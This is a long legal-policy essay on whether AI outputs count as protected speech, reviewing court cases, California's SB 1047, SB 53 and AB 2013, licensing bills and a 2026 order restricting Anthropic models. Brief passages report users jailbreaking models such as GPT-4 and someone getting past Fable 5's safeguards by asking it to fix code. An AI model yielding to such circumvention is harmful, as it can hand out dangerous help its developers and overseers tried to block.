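These cases suggest that listeners get less protection when the speaker has none. But Bridges faced expulsion from a country where he lived, while Mandel was asking to be let in, so immigration law may explain part of the difference. In both *Mandel* and *Pell*, the listeners lost the chance to meet the speaker in person. Americans could still read Mandel's books, and the Court had held that prisoners may send uncensored letters. A ban on certain AI outputs is more like the law in *Lamont* because it stops the words themselves. Salib could reply that people could still find the same ideas in books and on websites, which is true for most ideas.

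A more serious problem is that the statute in *Mandel* singled out a political view. A court that followed the case on AI might have to uphold a ban on chatbots that argue for communism. Salib would require the government's reason to be genuine, which should defeat a law meant to protect the governor from criticism, but a legislature can sincerely believe that an ideology is dangerous. *Lamont* is the better guide for laws about political ideas. Neither case offers much guidance on a law against instructions for making nerve gas.

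Treating AI as a tool leads to a similar disagreement. On the panel, Rozenshtein suggested that a court might treat a language model like a typewriter and apply intermediate scrutiny. Volokh answered that courts don't apply a milder test just because speech requires a tool. He said a city may ban bullhorns at night because they are loud, but it may not tax typewriters that people use for particular messages. He struggled to think of a content-neutral reason to regulate language models before naming their use of electricity.

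Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, asked whether mandatory safety audits would be content-neutral. Volokh thought most would not be, because the danger almost always comes from what the output says, even when the harm is physical, such as someone eating a poisonous mushroom. Paul Ohm, who moderated the panel, suggested a rule that makes users take a break every 20 minutes, and Volokh accepted that this was at least plausibly content-neutral. Volokh's view fits most rules about outputs, but it does not settle which test applies, because Salib argues that a law aimed at physical harm can mention content and still face only intermediate scrutiny.

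### Do developers have a message?

Salib's argument about creators assumes that they are not trying to say anything in particular. Developers now describe their aims in ways that make this assumption harder to accept. Barthold quotes OpenAI's statement that it works "at every stage" of training to instil its principles, policies and human values in its models. He also cites the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model.

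The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives an example of how such choices affect a model's output. A developer can tell the people who rate the model's answers to favor answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change over answers that deny it, or the reverse. Barthold recalls that in early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

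Salib anticipated part of this argument. He accepts that rating a model's answers might itself be expressive, though he thinks it is more like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe, and he denies that it turns the later outputs into the developer's speech. That seems right for answers about the rootworm but not for answers about the climate. If a company decides what its model should say on a disputed subject, tests whether the model says it, and retrains the model when it does not, the answer is a message from the company in any ordinary sense. A parent has no comparable control over what a child says about an aunt. A law that forbade the answer would therefore burden the company's own speech.

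The same documents count against developers when the output is dangerous. Barthold lists hacking instructions and help with illegal weapons among the things AI firms try to keep out of their models' answers. If a model gives such help anyway, the answer violates the developer's rules, and the developer can hardly claim that answer as its own message.

Barthold would reply that an editor does not have to choose every word. In a 1995 case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court protected organizers who let in almost anyone and did not edit the marchers' themes. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, but his paintings are protected expression. However, Pollock could look at a canvas before he showed it to anyone, while no one at an AI company sees a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

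### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, was the first to face the question directly, in a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

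Garcia argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she relied on a case about a talking cat, a precedent the company's lawyers called "misplaced".

On May 21, 2025, Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had allowed a beer seller to challenge a sales ban on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that those rights were at stake, and it did not persuade her at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video game characters and social media posts without explaining the resemblance. She found Barrett's opinion in *Moody* instructive and thought the chatbot was closer to Barrett's example of an AI system that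 makes the choices itself. She let most of the case proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages.

Conway declined to decide the question early, and she did not hold that AI output falls outside the First Amendment. Her reasoning is still awkward for both Salib and Volokh. They treat listeners as having rights even when there is no protected speaker. Conway accepted that users could have such rights, but then looked for a human's expressive choice behind the words. If listeners' rights depend on such a choice, they add little protection beyond what speakers' rights already provide.

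FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so the company asked Conway for permission. FIRE supported the request, arguing that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades. EFF reports that Conway decided not to refer the question to the appeals court at that time. The case settled in January 2026, according to Branum, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

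Other suits over chatbots continue. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, and a North Carolina court, in a case against TikTok, also relied on Barrett's opinion in 2025. Both cases concern social media, but they show that judges are treating the question Barrett left unanswered as guidance.

### Speech without a speaker who means it

Branum describes two arguments that go further than Salib's. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy say that machine output lacks "speech certainty", because no human speaker knows what the output will be when the model generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the most advanced models have no communicative intent and so produce no speech.

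Both arguments describe most outputs accurately, but they are weak because they address only the source of the words, when a censor usually cares about the effect on readers. If a government banned chatbots that criticize it, to use EFF's example, it would be trying just as much to control public opinion whether or not the chatbots meant what they wrote. FIRE warns that a no-speech rule would give government "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. This objection is fair against a rule that leaves outputs with no protection, but it overstates the danger of Salib's version, which keeps some protection for listeners.

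Branum objects on practical grounds that if the First Amendment protects a text only when a person wrote or adopted it, somebody has to prove that a person did. Suppose a state requires a label on machine-generated election advertising but exempts the same words when a human writes them. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. It is unclear whether the volunteer has adopted those messages.

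No available tool can establish whether a person or a model wrote a text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. A digital credential can prove that a real person controls an account, but that person may be posting text that a model wrote. Branum expects governments and platforms to check identities instead, which would make people lose their anonymity. A state could defend such checks as only an incidental burden on human speech, much as Texas defended its age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

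This objection is strongest against rules for text already circulating online. Branum accepts that a law about a known chatbot provider can be applied without identifying any unknown author, and Salib is mainly interested in laws of that kind, which apply to a model before anyone has adopted its words. For posts of uncertain origin, the effect on anonymous writers would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. They would lose little if the government had to show that no person had written or adopted a text, but many would have to give up their anonymity to be heard if they had to show that someone had.

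## What the answer means for SB 1047 and later safety laws

When Salib and colleagues defended SB 1047 in June 2024, the California senate had passed the bill and it looked likely to become law. It applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and to models as capable as those. A developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. A developer that could not certify this had to take precautions to keep users from using the model in such ways.

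A company that runs a model on its own servers can detect and block dangerous requests, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Salib and colleagues therefore accepted that SB 1047 would restrict some open releases, but only for models that developers could not certify as safe.

### The free speech objection and the reply

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued against the bill in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It called SB 1047 an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning code, and cited Supreme Court decisions that protect online communication and video games. It also objected to requiring developers to certify, under penalty of perjury and before testing had shown what a model could do, that the model would "not come close to possessing a hazardous capability".

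The constitutional claim is weaker than the practical one. The video game decision does not make all code speech. The bill also let the developer, not an official, decide whether a model was safe, so it resembled a licence less than the phrase "prior restraint" suggests. But having to make a vague promise under penalty of perjury could easily discourage a careful company from releasing a harmless model.

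Salib and colleagues replied that the bill restricted model weights because of what they do, and that the outputs it restricted are at most tools for expression or something people have an interest in hearing. They argued that courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and that the bill would survive it. The Supreme Court has accepted preventing petty crime as a substantial interest, so preventing mass casualties must be one too. Even if outputs were partly expressive, the Court has long allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or gives material help to foreign terrorists.

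They wrote that the law might fail even this test if California rejected every safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet, because neither practice would be tailored to the law's legitimate purpose. They thought a strict standard set in good faith would be constitutional even if no current model could meet it.

Salib's law review article lists him as law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, which published a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His biography under the Lawfare essay omits this role. His co-authors did not share a view of the bill's merits, and the essay took no position on them.

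### The final text and the veto

The legislature changed the bill substantially before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) went through the final version in the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" against disaster, but the final text required "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. Developers would also have had to test their models, publish their safety plans and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

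Rozenshtein described the result as a kind of negligence law that the state could enforce before anyone was hurt. This probably made the bill easier to defend under the First Amendment, because a duty of care is an ordinary burden on business. Dean Ball, a policy researcher on the podcast, still thought it was unclear what reasonable care would mean for a technology that changes so quickly.

The drafters also dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut down open models, although anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model took on a developer's duties. Rozenshtein, who had argued in June that the bill was constitutional, was still worried. He said on the podcast that, as he read it, the bill "basically banned open source" for the more powerful models to come. Ball also found it hard to see how such models could be both open and lawful. A law can be constitutional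 and still unwise, but a court judging whether SB 1047 burdened more speech than necessary would have had to consider its effect on open models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no court reviewed it. Rozenshtein thought the duty of care led to the veto.

### One rule under four tests

Suppose a state forbids a company to release a model that, during a safety evaluation, gives usable instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon. Experts try to get the instructions from the model, and if they succeed, the company must fix the problem or keep the model off the market.

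If outputs are protected speech, strict scrutiny applies, because evaluators have to read an answer to know whether it describes nerve gas or something harmless. Salib thinks a rule limited to the most dangerous outputs might survive. The state's interest is almost certainly compelling, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is narrowly tailored. A company could argue that, instead of holding back everything else the model can write, the state should require it to block the dangerous answers or require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. The state could answer that users have repeatedly found ways around such blocks. Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about a rule like this. They point out that the Supreme Court does not demand perfect tailoring, and suggest modelling the evaluations on the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

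The state would lose under *Brandenburg* because nobody in the evaluation means to cause a crime and no crime is imminent. However, the Court wrote that test for people who urge others to break the law, and a recipe for nerve gas need not urge anyone to do anything. A court might well choose a different test, such as the rule on speech integral to crime.

The rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law that confined adult cinemas to certain parts of a city. The law identified the cinemas by the films they showed, but the city justified it as a way to prevent crime nearby, so the Court did not treat it as censorship. Salib reasons that a state may likewise identify dangerous outputs by their content if its aim is to prevent deaths. The rule should cover real help with making especially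 dangerous compounds, not chemistry in general.

The comparison with cinemas is imperfect. Nerve gas instructions are dangerous because somebody may learn from them, whereas the crime that Renton feared did not depend on what anyone learned from a film. Renton's cinemas could also open elsewhere in the city, while the company in the example cannot release its model anywhere in the state. Salib answers that people would still have word processors, social media and safer AI systems. Those alternatives would serve someone writing an essay well, but they would be poor substitutes for someone who needs that particular model.

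Under *Mandel*, the government needs only a legitimate and genuine reason, and the rule easily meets that standard. Unlike the statute in that case, which excluded people for their politics, this rule can define what it forbids without mentioning politics.

### The problem of less dangerous outputs

The narrow rule may do little good, because an evaluation covers only a small sample of what users will try. Soon after the release of models such as GPT-4, users found prompts that produced answers the developers had worked to eliminate. Salib concludes that regulators must also act on milder warning signs, and he calls this margin a "buffer zone". A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, for example, may be easy to push into explaining how to make VX, a nerve agent.

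Strict scrutiny leaves little room for a safety margin, since the state would be restricting answers that are not themselves catastrophic. Salib cites *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), a case about a federal law meant to protect children from online pornography. The Supreme Court kept the law on hold because filtering software might have protected children with less burden on adults. Intermediate scrutiny would give the state more room to restrict such answers.

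A legislature could reduce the difficulty by varying the legal consequences of dangerous outputs. Salib suggests keeping a model off the market if its outputs are regularly very dangerous, and imposing liability for each output if dangerous outputs are rare and only mildly dangerous. A state could also treat an answer about rat poison as a reason for more testing rather than as a violation. That would burden much less speech and still give regulators the warning they want.

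Whether outputs count as speech therefore matters less for the narrow rule than much of the debate implies. If preventing mass death can satisfy strict scrutiny, a ban on releasing models that readily explain how to make VX may survive even if outputs are speech. The classification would still affect the ban's chances, and it could decide whether the buffer zone survives.

The answer also affects how much evidence the state needs. Mark and Scher draw on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think a court could use similar reasoning to accept AI-assisted biological weapons as a compelling concern, but might find the loss of human control over AI too abstract. Under intermediate scrutiny,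 even loss of control would probably qualify as an important government interest, since the Court has accepted goals as ordinary as highway safety and saving energy.

### False and bigoted outputs

Salib expects rules on dangerous outputs to be the easiest to defend in court, rules on false outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules on bigoted outputs to be the hardest to defend.

The law protects many false statements by people because fear of punishment could also silence the truths and opinions mixed in with them. Salib argues that this reason doesn't apply if the speaker has no rights. Listeners mainly want help in finding the truth, and falsehoods do little to provide it. He would still let regulators police only factual accuracy, not opinion.

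Salib's theory gives government the most new power here, which is worrying. Officials and citizens often disagree about what counts as a fact, for example during an epidemic or after a close election. A court that followed *Mandel* would seldom stop officials who were sincerely wrong.

Bigoted outputs are harder to regulate because a law against them singles out a viewpoint. The Supreme Court has struck down a law that punished racist "fighting words" (extreme personal insults) but not other fighting words. *Mandel* allowed a viewpoint restriction, but Salib concedes that immigration and national security may explain that result. He advises cautious legislators to write broader rules that forbid threats of every kind, or require accurate and fair decisions for everyone. Such rules would also prevent much racial harm.

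### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 revived an idea from SB 1047's final text by requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. These laws do not restrict what models can output, so it does not matter whether outputs are speech. But a company that publishes a report is certainly speaking, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

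*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), first published in Lawfare, explains how courts review such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when government tells someone what to say. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny called the Central Hudson test. The most lenient test, Zauderer, allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive Zauderer, but courts have recently narrowed its use.

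The first important AI case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and he rejected xAI's argument that the law was really an attempt to remove bias from training data.

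Bernal still applied the stricter Central Hudson test, because the Supreme Court has used Zauderer only for misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". When Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June, the law was in force and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit.

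SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because a risk assessment involves more judgment than a list of data sources. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, partly because it required companies to "opine on" those risks. It has also rejected compulsory cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. California's best reply is that much of SB 53 makes companies publish their own policies. The same court suggested in a social media case that a state may require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

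### Licensing and approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law when it appeared. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Mark and Scher examine a licensing system of this kind, based partly on the approval of aircraft and new drugs, in which a developer might need permission to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it online.

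If models or their outputs are speech, an approval requirement is a requirement to get a licence to speak. Mark and Scher think it could still be constitutional as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the law has adequate safeguards. The law must set clear standards for approval and require a prompt decision, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. If a court considers the scheme content-neutral, like a permit system for events in a public park, the law doesn't need these safeguards.

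Clear standards may be the hardest requirement to meet. On the podcast about SB 1047, Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said nobody yet knew which evaluations would show whether a model could cause critical harm. A vague standard would let officials cite safety to reject a model whose politics they disliked. Mark and Scher acknowledge that safety training can shift a model's political slant by accident, so a company might argue the government had forced it to change what its model says. They reply that safety training is meant to prevent dangerous conduct, unlike the training that makes the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square protests.

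Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to justify. Researchers' papers are speech under any theory. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal district court did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

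### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models without any new law, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those among Anthropic's own employees. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The government did not publicly explain its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

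Commerce relied on export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. The essay responds that the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt object code, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

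The order would also do poorly under Mark and Scher's safeguards. Commerce sent it as a confidential letter, without public standards that another company could follow. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans lost access to the models too, so a court that took listeners' rights seriously would have had to consider theirs. National security is the kind of reason that succeeded in *Mandel*, but a court can hardly judge whether a reason is genuine until the government states it.

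Some critics went further and sought full protection for models. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Preston Byrne's argument that someone using a language model is both speaker and listener, so controlling the model's use regulates expression. thezvi doubts that courts would agree, and predicts that if they did, the government would stop companies from training powerful models or keep people from obtaining them. This prediction gives companies a reason to be careful about which precedents they seek, though it is about politics and doesn't answer Byrne's argument.

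Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. The company depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the statutes on export control, economic emergencies and administrative procedure. It also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers to protect the free flow of information. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime.

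Within days, on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. It lifted the order on June 30, according to adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* criticizes both sides for settling privately, which left the next company without guidance. Once the order was lifted, an injunction would have had little to stop, and no court appears to have decided whether the order restricted anyone's speech.
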